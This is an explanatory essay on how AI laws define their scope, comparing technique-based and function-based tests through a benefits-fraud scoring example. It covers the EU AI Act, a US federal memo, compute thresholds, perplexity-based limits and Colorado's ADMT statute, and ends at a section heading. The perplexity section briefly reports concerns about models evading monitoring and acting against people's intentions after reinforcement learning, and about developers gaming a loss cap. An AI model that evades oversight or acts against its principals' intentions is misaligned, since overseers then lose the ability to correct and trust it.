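# Should AI oversight obligations depend on the technique a system uses or on the function it performs?

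## How a law decides which systems it covers

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on organisations that build or use software. These may include assessing a system's risks or telling people that software contributed to a decision about them. Each law has to define which systems it covers, and lawmakers have done this in two main ways. Some laws cover systems based on how they work, for instance whether they learned from data or follow instructions that people wrote. Others cover systems based on what they do, such as screening job applicants or helping to decide who gets a benefit. The two approaches often cover the same software, but when they differ, a program can be subject to a full set of duties in one jurisdiction and none in another.

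A law's scope clause determines which systems it covers. According to Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), such a clause settles what a regulation covers, whom it binds, where it applies and when. The choice between technique and function concerns what the regulation covers. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies only to systems that meet its definition of an AI system, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain. A program outside that definition creates no obligations under the Act, however many people it affects, though privacy or discrimination law may still apply.

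A scope clause is over-inclusive if it covers systems that need no oversight, and under-inclusive if it misses systems that do. Schuett links over-inclusiveness to the legal principle of proportionality (a law should do no more than its aim requires) and under-inclusiveness to effectiveness. He also wants definitions to be understandable, precise, easy to apply and able to survive technical change. These requirements conflict, because a list of named techniques gives clear answers only until somebody invents a new one, while a phrase loose enough to last for decades tends to cover a lot of software that needs no oversight. Schuett found that existing definitions of AI were flexible but over-inclusive and imprecise.

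### Technique, function and impact

A *technique test* is a scope clause that selects systems by how they were built or how they produce their output. A *function test* selects systems by the task they perform, whatever technique they use. An *impact test*, which drafters often attach to a function test, selects systems by how seriously their output affects people.

Real legal texts mix technique tests and function tests. *What's in a name?* (Winters, 2022) collected definitions for the privacy group EPIC, including those in two American bills. The bill from Washington, D.C., applied a function test and a technique test together. It covered decisions about a person's access to "important life opportunities", but only where the process used machine learning, artificial intelligence or something similar. The bill from Washington State covered any software, whatever its technique, designed to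 "automate, aid, or replace" a decision process that affects residents' welfare or rights. It exempted calculators and spreadsheets only if they played no part in such decisions.

### One task, four ways to build it

Suppose a benefits agency pays people who are out of work or on low wages. Some payments are too high, often because someone reported income late or wrongly, and the agency has too few investigators to check every claim. It wants software that flags the claims most worth investigating.

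The oldest way to build this software is to write the rules down. Experienced staff agree that it should flag anyone with four or more late reports, or with two or more and an irregular income. A programmer then codes these rules. This is a *rule-based system*, which applies instructions written by people and learns nothing from data. If the rules are bad, somebody has to notice and rewrite them.

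Alternatively, the agency can let old cases set the numbers. It takes some thousands of claims that investigators have already checked and notes, for each, how many reports came late, whether the income was irregular and whether there was in fact an overpayment. Then it fits a *logistic regression*, a formula that adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes most likely. Say the formula comes out as:

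score = −3 + 0.8 × (number of late reports) + 1.2 (if income is irregular)

The score can be any number, so a second step squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where e is about 2.718

A claimant with two late reports and irregular income scores −3 + 1.6 + 1.2 = −0.2, which gives a probability of about 0.45. If the agency sets its cut-off at 0.4, the software flags this person. A few other claimants, for comparison:

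| Late reports | Income | Score | Probability | Flag at 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | regular | −3.0 | 0.05 | no |
| 1 | irregular | −1.0 | 0.27 | no |
| 2 | irregular | −0.2 | 0.45 | yes |
| 3 | regular | −0.6 | 0.35 | no |
| 4 | regular | 0.2 | 0.55 | yes |

The probability passes 0.4 at the second late report for people with irregular income and at the fourth for people with regular income. These are the same rules the staff wrote down, so the two programs would flag the same people and differ only in where the thresholds came from. The match is contrived, and imitating a regression with more inputs would take a very long list of rules. But the example shows that a technique test can treat two programs differently even when they behave identically.

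A regression this small is a *simple statistical model*, with so few weights that a person can read them and redo the sum on paper. It also fits the description of machine learning that the law professor Margot Kaminski gave to a Colorado task force. *Defining “AI”* describes machine learning as a set of methods for generalising rules from data to reach a prediction or some other desired result, and a *model* as what those methods produce.

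The agency could also train a much larger model, such as a neural network, which is made up of layers of small calculations. Each layer passes its results to the next, and training adjusts perhaps millions of weights bit by bit. The agency can give the network the whole file, including payment histories and the text of letters. The European Commission explains that such systems pick out useful features from raw data by themselves. Nobody therefore has to decide in advance that late reports matter, but a person can learn little from reading the weights. The network also gives a probability, and the agency can apply the same cut-off of 0.4. An engineer can rerun the calculation and get 0.45 again, but may be unable to explain briefly why this claimant scored 0.45 and the neighbour 0.2.

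Finally, the agency could give the job to an *AI agent*, which combines a general-purpose model with software that lets it use tools. The model is typically a large language model, which learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can do many different tasks. A manager types an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Go through this week's claims and flag any that look wrong." The agent plans its own steps. It might open a case file, query a payroll database, compare dates, read a letter from a landlord and add the claim to the investigators' list with a short note. On the next claim it might do something else. Nobody specified beforehand which steps it would take or which facts would count, and the manager could have used the same agent to write the agency's press releases.

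The claimant's experience is the same in all four versions. A letter arrives asking for payslips and bank statements, an investigator goes through the file, and the claimant worries about the next payment. The letter doesn't reveal which technique was used. If the claimant asks why they received it, the rules and the regression allow a short, exact answer, but the other two versions may not.

France uses a system close to the regression version. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026*, a technical note from the national family-benefits fund, describes a logistic regression in use since January 2026. The fund's statisticians fitted the model to 12,000 randomly chosen files that inspectors had checked. It estimates the chance that a household was overpaid by at least 600 euros over at least six months. A 17-variable form of the model scores the months before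 the fund began filling in income declarations automatically, an 11-variable form scores the months since, and the software combines the two results.

The agency publishes the weights as odds ratios. *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations, explains that each odds ratio is e raised to the power of the weight. In the invented formula above, each late report multiplies the odds of an overpayment by about 2.2. In the French model for the earlier months, receiving in-work benefit averaging more than 250 euros a month multiplies the odds by 2.7, compared with receiving none.

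Every month the software scores all recipients, and inspectors see a list with the highest scores first. In 2024, when an older version of the model was running, the list accounted for fewer than 1 percent of the agency's checks but 46 percent of its on-site inspections. Most of the other checks began with a mismatch between the agency's data and another body's, which is closer to the rule-based version. So a single agency already uses more than one technique to flag people. The agency also does not seem to regard the regression as AI. Cnaf's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), the minutes of an October meeting, records that the ethics committee discussed the regression at length and then put off the subject of artificial intelligence to 2026.

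### Four families of definitions

Almost every legal definition of AI, whether in force or proposed, derives from one of four earlier definitions, according to *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from the policy programme Aspen Digital (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026).

The oldest of these definitions of "artificial intelligence" is in a US defence act of 2018. It offers five alternative descriptions, among them systems that learn from experience, systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, and "a set of techniques, including machine learning". The Pentagon wanted a broad definition, partly to coordinate its spending.

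The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined "AI system" in 2019 and revised the definition in 2023. Under the revised definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The EU's definition is similar. Whether these definitions cover rule-based systems depends on what "infers" means, and the handbook's contributors disagree about that. Margaret Mitchell, writing on the OECD text, holds that rule-based systems do not infer. Rumman Chowdhury, writing on a 2024 Colorado act with nearly the same wording, counts rule-based systems as covered. The agency's hand-written rules are therefore outside the definition on Mitchell's reading but can be inside it on Chowdhury's.

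A third line of definitions descends from the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that the US Congress never passed. Its term is "automated decision system", a computational process that makes a decision affecting consumers or helps a human to make one. Machine learning and statistics appear in the text only as examples. Canada's government has a similar definition for its own systems, which lists rules, regression and neural networks together. These definitions classify systems by function, and California and Colorado now use a closely related term, *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT). Critics object that such wording would cover a spreadsheet. B Cavello, one of the handbook's editors, accepts that it would but argues that a spreadsheet is a very consequential technology if somebody uses it to make consequential decisions.

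The newest family, "general-purpose AI", comes from the EU's AI Act and covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It does not fit neatly into either the technique-based or the function-based approach, because it is defined by what a model could do, and a model that can do almost anything has no particular function to test.

### Tests in sequence

A law's definition of AI seldom settles its scope alone. In Aspen Digital's closing essay, Nicholas Garcia observes that companion terms such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision" often determine who has duties and when. Kaminski similarly advised the Colorado task force that the definition is often broad and that other parts of the law narrow what it covers.

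The EU's AI Act applies two tests for most of its duties. A system must first count as AI, which is a test of technique, and must then fall into one of the listed classes of risky use. The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to carry no duties because they fall outside those classes. The 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act also had several tests, but none of them concerned technique. It covered any system that used computation to produce a basis for a decision, then narrowed this to "critical decisions" on matters such as jobs, housing and health care, and to companies above a certain size.

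When a law applies two tests in sequence, a system must pass both to be covered, so a broad second test cannot bring back a system that the first excluded. If the first test is about technique and the agency's hand-written rules fail it, nobody examines how those rules affect claimants. If the first test is about function, all four versions go on to the impact test, including versions so simple that the extra paperwork might protect no one.

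Laws with a function test must also set how much an output has to count in the decision. The D.C. bill required that a decision rest on the algorithm at least "in significant part", whereas the Washington State bill required only that software aid the decision. This threshold matters in the French dispute because European data-protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. La Quadrature du Net argues that the score is itself such a decision, and quotes committee minutes from November 2025 according to which inspectors check nearly every file in the top 1 percent. Cnaf replies that inspectors also weigh other information, plan their rounds around travel and can depart from the list. Both arguments would be the same if the agency used a neural network instead of a regression.

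### What would settle the choice

The case for a technique test depends on the factual claim that systems which learn or infer pose dangers that other software does not. Supporters of function tests deny this claim, or deny that it matters much. Winters, for example, asserts that a less complex system does not have "a lesser capacity to be harmful or inaccurate". Evidence can support or undermine that assertion.

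Legal texts and official guidance show which systems each test covers on paper, and theoretical argument shows what each test has to assume. Reports of harm help to assess under-inclusiveness. If simple rules and small regressions have wrongly cost people money or work, a law that exempts them leaves a real gap, although such reports cannot show how common the harm is. Experiments can hold the task fixed and vary the model to test whether complexity worsens errors, bias or misplaced trust. If it does, the case for the technique test is much stronger. Counts of the systems in use can measure over-inclusiveness, which is otherwise usually argued from examples such as spreadsheets. Statutes in other fields have named particular technologies, and their records show how such wording ages. AI agents pose a particular problem for the function test, because a manager can give the software its function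 with a one-line instruction long after its developer has finished building it.

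## Laws that look at how a system is built

The best-known technique test in force is in the EU's AI Act, and its drafters revised it more than once. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions and is developed with at least one technique listed in an annex. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

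That annex would have easily settled the hardest question in the benefits example. Logistic regression is a statistical approach, so the regression version would have been covered. But the annex would also have covered a trend line in a spreadsheet, which is a statistical approach, and the software that plans a delivery van's route, which uses a search method. The Commission wanted the power to update the annex as techniques changed. Updates could have added new techniques that the list missed, but they would not have solved the problem of its breadth.

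National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, dropped the annex in late 2022. They wrote machine learning and the logic- and knowledge-based approaches into the definition itself and left out statistics. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that named no techniques and borrowed much of its wording from the OECD, which was revising its own definition at the time. The OECD's revision introduced the verb "infers", added "content" to the outputs, and allowed for implicit objectives, where the 2019 text had required humans to define them. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 follows the OECD's revised text and lists the techniques only in recital 12. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, help courts interpret the law but create no duties of their own.

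### Seven elements, of which one does the sorting

Article 3(1) of the Act is one long sentence. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines divide it into seven elements, most of which exclude very little.

| Element | The Commission's reading | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Any hardware and software, including quantum and even biological computers | No software at all |
| Autonomy | Some independence from human control; producing an output from typed-in data is enough | Tools that a person works entirely by hand |
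| Adaptiveness | Learning after deployment, which a system "may" show | Nothing, because it is optional |
| Objectives | Goals that a developer encoded, or that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour | Almost nothing |
| Inference | Working out how to generate outputs, by means of AI techniques | "Simpler traditional software" |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Very little |
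| Influence | Effects on physical objects or on digital spaces | Systems whose output changes nothing |

The rule-based version of the benefits software easily meets six of the seven. It runs on a computer, it produces a flag that no official typed in, and the flag leads an investigator to look through somebody's file. Whether it qualifies depends on whether it infers.

In the everyday sense, a program that takes two facts about a claimant and reaches a conclusion is inferring. But nearly every program infers in that sense, so the definition would exclude almost nothing. The Commission avoids this by applying the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to how the system was built. The system must have got its method through machine learning or through logic- and knowledge-based techniques. Recital 12 similarly refers to a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or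 data". The regression's weights were derived this way, unlike the hand-written thresholds.

Recital 12 also excludes from the definition any system "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This is hard to reconcile with the logic- and knowledge-based approaches the same recital includes, because people also write the rules of expert systems. Lawyers writing for Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, call this an apparent contradiction and think the Commission's guidelines made it worse.

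The two halves can be reconciled by comparing two programs. The first has one instruction, to flag anyone with four or more late reports. In the second, staff have stored separate statements: people with irregular income must report monthly, a missed report leaves a month unverified, and three unverified months call for a check. Software called an inference engine links these statements and concludes that a particular claimant needs checking. People wrote every statement, but nobody wrote down that conclusion or the steps leading to it. The Commission counts systems like the second as AI, and gives as an example early medical programs that used the knowledge of many doctors to diagnose patients from their symptoms.

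The distinction is a weak basis for a legal boundary, although computer scientists would recognise it. The Commission's guidelines also apply it inconsistently. Paragraph 39 lists sorting, searching and matching among the operations by which a knowledge-based system reasons, while paragraph 46 excludes database software that sorts and filters. Paragraph 39 treats medical expert systems as AI, but paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ.

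### The exclusions, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraphs 40 to 51 deal with software that falls outside the definition. The Commission concedes in paragraph 41 that some of this software can infer "in a narrow manner", but reasons that it may still fall outside the definition because it has a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust its own output.

Paragraphs 42 to 45 concern mathematical optimisation, which means finding the values that make some quantity as large or as small as possible. Weather forecasters, for example, use machine learning to approximate turbulence and the physics inside clouds, because the full calculation is slow, and then use the results in an established physical model. Satellite operators use machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth. In both cases, the learned component speeds up a calculation that engineers already knew how to do.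 The Commission contrasts these systems with ones that adjust their "decision making models in an intelligent way". It adds that long-established use can be a sign that a system does no more than basic data processing.

Paragraphs 46 and 47 cover basic data processing, meaning software that follows fixed human instructions with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, such as an ordinary spreadsheet or a database query for last month's customers. The Commission also includes descriptive statistics, such as a dashboard that displays average sales by region, partly because the dashboard "does not recommend how to improve sales". This reason is odd in a technique test because it concerns what the software does for its user. If the vendor added a line suggesting which product to promote, the dashboard might no longer be clearly excluded, even though it displayed the same averages.

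Paragraph 48 excludes classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses the minimax method. The program looks several moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will always choose the most damaging reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula written by hand, without learning from data. But minimax is a search method, and paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI.

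Simple prediction systems come last, in paragraphs 49 to 51. Examples include systems that predict that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average, or that a support request will take as long as the average past request. The Commission accepts that such systems may technically use machine learning, but excludes any such system "due to its performance". Read literally, the exclusion covers any system that performs no better than a basic statistical rule. It would then apply even to a large neural network whose forecasts were no better than last week's average.

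The paragraphs therefore exclude software based on who wrote its rules, how long people have used the method, what the output is for and how well it predicts. Only the first ground, who wrote the rules or whether anything was learned from data, is strictly a test of technique. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says no exhaustive list is possible. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

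### Is logistic regression covered?

The argument with the most money behind it concerns a sentence in paragraph 42 that excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Many decisions about people use logistic regression, including credit scoring, insurance underwriting and the monthly ranking of French benefit recipients.

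The lawyers at Data Protection Report, writing on the draft guidelines, took the sentence to suggest that regression could fall outside the definition. They expected banks and insurers to welcome this, because lenders and life insurers commonly use regression to score customers, and many of those systems would otherwise count as high-risk. They also suggested a reason for the exclusion that the Commission had not given. The Act may be aimed at new technologies whose dangers are not yet fully understood, and a method that statisticians have used for decades would be less of a concern. They were tentative about all of this, since a regulator or a court might not follow the guidelines, and they doubted that the exclusion would help a system that combined regression with other techniques.

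The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, reads the same sentence the other way. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) responded to the first version of the guidelines, but the sentences it criticises are still in the final text of July 2025. ICCL argues that paragraph 42 is about systems for improving optimisation and mentions regression only as an example of the methods those systems speed up. A regression that scores people instead produces a decision model, and paragraph 45 leaves decision models inside the definition.

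The group's other argument rests on recital 12, under which an AI system goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The ICCL reads this to mean that any one of the three is enough. It argues that fitting a regression to past cases is learning and produces a model, so the Commission cannot say both that such models infer and that they remain basic data processing. The ICCL also calls the appeal to long use "bizarre" and thinks a method's age should be irrelevant.

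On the wording of the Act, the ICCL has the stronger argument. The benefits regression derives a model from data, which is almost exactly the capability that recital 12 describes. Paragraph 34 of the guidelines also supports the ICCL, since it gives "fraud detection systems that are trained on labelled transaction data" as a standard example of machine learning. A model fitted to claims that investigators have marked as overpaid or correct is very close to that example.

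The lawyers' reading of paragraph 42 is more natural than the ICCL acknowledges. In the next sentence, the Commission explains that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and most people would call regressions "models". The Commission may simply have written a bad sentence. Until a court rules, a bank can cite the paragraph in its favour, and a claimant can respond with the recital.

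### The benefits software under the EU text

The neural-network version is an AI system under any reading. The guidelines treat deep learning as a subset of machine learning, and the agency could rely on paragraph 49 only if a basic rule performed as well. The regression version is probably an AI system too, for the reasons just given, though the agency could argue otherwise. The version with hand-written rules probably isn't one, unless the agency runs the rules through an inference engine.

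The word "solely" makes that last answer incomplete. Suppose the agency's statisticians fit the regression, read off the thresholds at which it flags people, and give them to a programmer to write as rules. The finished program is identical to the one based on the staff's experience. But people did not define its rules solely by themselves, because the thresholds came from data, and the Commission's emphasis on the building phase suggests that the program should count as AI. An inspector who had only the program could not tell where the thresholds came from. The evidence would be in the agency's emails and working files, which an agency that wanted to avoid the Act would have a reason not to keep. A similar doubt arises when an AI agent writes the rules and an official only approves them.

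Because of this uncertainty, the lawyers suggest setting aside word processors and similar tools at once, then checking everything else against the list of regulated uses. They would turn to the definition of AI only if a tool falls under one of those uses. Companies that follow this advice will apply the function test first, although the Act puts it second.

### What the 2026 amendments left alone

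The European Parliament and Council could have settled these questions in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in many places and, according to the law firm Cooley, entered into force on 27 July. In Article 3, it rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added definitions of two categories of company based on size, but it left the seven-element definition of an AI system as the EU adopted it in 2024.

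The change to "safety component" makes that clause more like a function test. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger somebody.

Technique still matters in other parts of the amended Act. Article 10 requires good-quality training data for high-risk systems that involve "the training of AI models with data". For high-risk systems that do not, the requirements apply only to the data used in testing. Lawmakers therefore expect some high-risk AI systems to involve no training, which supports the Commission's view that at least some knowledge-based software counts as AI. The amendments also create a list of codes for the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale. Some of the codes refer to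 the underlying technology, so a body must show competence in the techniques it examines. In these provisions, technique helps decide which duties apply to a system the law already covers, or who is qualified to inspect it.

### A federal memo with the line in a different place

The US government uses a technique test for its own software, which addresses regression in one sentence. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), better known as M-25-21, sets out rules for federal agencies. Russell Vought issued it as director of the White House Office of Management and Budget. It takes its definition of AI from the 2018 defence act and adds instructions on how to read it.

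One instruction is that "no system should be considered too simple to qualify". A system can qualify whatever its type of model, however few parameters or little training data it has, and whether or not a person supervises its output. A logistic regression with two inputs qualifies because it learned its weights from data.

Another instruction in M-25-21 excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". One example is robotic process automation, software that repeats clerical steps such as copying figures from one form to another. The memo also excludes systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly. Coverage therefore depends on learning, regardless of a system's complexity.

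| Version of the software | EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Outside | Outside |
| Hand-written knowledge with an inference engine | Inside | Probably outside |
| Logistic regression | Disputed | Inside |
| Neural network | Inside | Inside |

An old-fashioned expert system can count as AI under the EU text but as ordinary software under the American one. A small regression is AI under the American text, but whether the EU text covers it is disputed. The American test is easier to apply because an agency has to establish only whether the system learned anything from data, although the thresholds copied from a regression would be hard to classify under that test too.

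M-25-21 imposes few duties on a system just because it is AI. The demanding duties apply to "high-impact AI", whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. That effect must be on a listed interest, such as civil rights, access to housing, credit or employment, access to critical government services, or health and safety. An agency using such a system must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and offer affected people a human review where appropriate. If the system does not comply, the agency must stop using it.

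Vought also lists purposes for which officials must presume a high impact, including deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit and "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services". An American agency with the regression version would therefore start by presuming that the strict duties apply. It could rebut this in writing, for instance by arguing that the score is not a principal basis for investigators' decisions about whom to visit.

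An agency using the hand-written version would have nothing to rebut. The memo gives no reason for leaving such software out. One possible reason is that other federal policies already govern information systems in general. The memo states that it does not replace those policies.

### Counting the operations used in training

All the tests so far apply to finished systems with a specific job. Lawmakers also wanted to regulate the largest general-purpose models before anyone had given them a job, so they set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models as well as providers of AI systems (scope article, in the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point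 operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Engineers estimate the number of operations with a rule of thumb:

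operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

A *token* is a word or a piece of a word. When a model reads one token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, which costs roughly four more. For a model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens, the sum is

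6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

The model falls below the EU line, at 63 percent of it. Some other invented models show how the total moves:

| Weights | Tokens | Operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | no | no |
| 70 billion | 30 trillion | 1.3 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | yes | no |
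| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | yes | yes |

The French benefits fund fitted a 17-variable regression to 12,000 files, which takes perhaps tens of millions of operations, about eighteen orders of magnitude fewer than the EU threshold. No compute threshold could sensibly cover both that regression and the models the EU threshold targets. That threshold is a proxy for what a model might be able to do, whoever uses it, and nobody intended it to protect benefit claimants.

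Compute is attractive as a legal test because a developer can calculate it before training begins, without needing a theory of intelligence or having to interpret the word "infers". But lawmakers care about ability, and compute is only one of the things that produce it.

The number of operations depends partly on the network's design. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the rule of thumb then counts only the weights in use. A model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion at a time would need 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. That is below the EU threshold, while the trillion-weight model in the table is above both thresholds. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year.

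The kind of training also matters. Developers first train a model to predict enormous quantities of text (*pretraining*), then give it tasks and reward good results (*reinforcement learning*). According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, progress in scaling up pretraining slowed after GPT-4. OpenAI scaled it up by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then retired that model. The large gains in mathematics and software engineering came from extensive reinforcement learning on pretrained models. Both laws count the operations used in reinforcement learning towards the total, but an operation in one stage may not add as much ability as an operation in the other. The count also leaves out the computing a model does after release, when it may work on a hard problem for minutes or hours.

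### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. In his account, modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, so how well the model predicts should be more informative than how much computing went into it.

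To calculate perplexity, an engineer takes a text that the model has never seen and records the probability the model gave to each actual next token. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the *loss*, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the loss is 0.92 and the perplexity is 2.5. This is about the same uncertainty as a choice between two and a half equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

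OpenAI published its own figures with the essay. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These are logarithms of perplexity, since perplexity cannot go below 1. If they are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.2.

The change looks small, but it has sped up sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published figures. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The data cover 13 models, which OpenAI measured on text from its own codebase. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the codebase is private, so a limit shared across developers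 would have to be measured on text they can all use.

Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

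Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a commentator who was unsure that it was the right metric but thought it "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity reflects these gains, which a count of operations misses, because a better predictor has lower perplexity no matter how much compute was used to train it.

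The most detailed objections came from Kaplan (2026), co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, a competitor. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, he presented the equivalent curve for Anthropic. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

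Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to the idea of an AI speed limit, shows that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

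In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capabilities index still rose over time, about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, and it may hold least under an actual cap, because companies would then put all their effort into methods the cap did not cover.

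Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. This is plausible because perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as how often it is right. Suppose one model predicts nine tokens out of ten correctly, giving each a probability of 0.6, but gives the true tenth token only 0.0001. Another predicts five correctly, again at 0.6, and gives the true token 0.3 on the five it gets wrong. The more accurate model has a perplexity of 4.0 and the less accurate one 2.4, because the first model's single confident mistake raises its perplexity so much. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) derives the general result that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models, and that a more confident model must also be correspondingly more accurate for perplexity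 to favour it.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining, though meant to make AI safer, would lead companies to put more into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

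Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The added measures describe what a finished model can do and what effect it has, so a limit based on them would depend much less on how the model was built.

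## Laws that look at what a system is used for

Colorado has written both technique-based and function-based scope clauses for much the same software. Its 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, started from a definition close to the OECD's, so a system had to infer how to generate its outputs to be covered, whatever its use. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced that act, drops the inference requirement. It covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision, judgment, or determination" about an individual. The act calls this automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and imposes duties when the output materially influences a consequential decision.

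A lawyer applying that text has to look at the computation, the decision, and how much the computation influences the decision. Almost any software meets the computation requirement. Most of the argument since May has been about influence.

### The law that never started

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats groups such as races or age groups. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and its duties were due to begin in February 2026. Companies objected to the cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's account, reports that the technology industry warned that firms would avoid doing business in the state. Legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026, then replaced the act less than seven weeks before that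 date.

The replacement passed quickly. According to the bill history in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced it on 1 May, the Senate gave its final approval by 34 votes to 1 on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later. Much of the text already existed. A framework from the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) defines "covered ADMT" in the same words as the act.

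The new act drops the duty of reasonable care. From 1 January 2027, a deployer must tell people that it uses covered ADMT. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it. That person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision. Developers must give deployers documentation, including the categories of training data as far as the developers know them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start, but in late November lawyers were still planning for 1 January.

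Colorado changed the duties and the scope clause together, so its experience can't show which one companies objected to more. A business that accepts a broad function test when the main consequence is a notice might oppose the same test if it triggered a yearly audit.

### A spreadsheet with conditions

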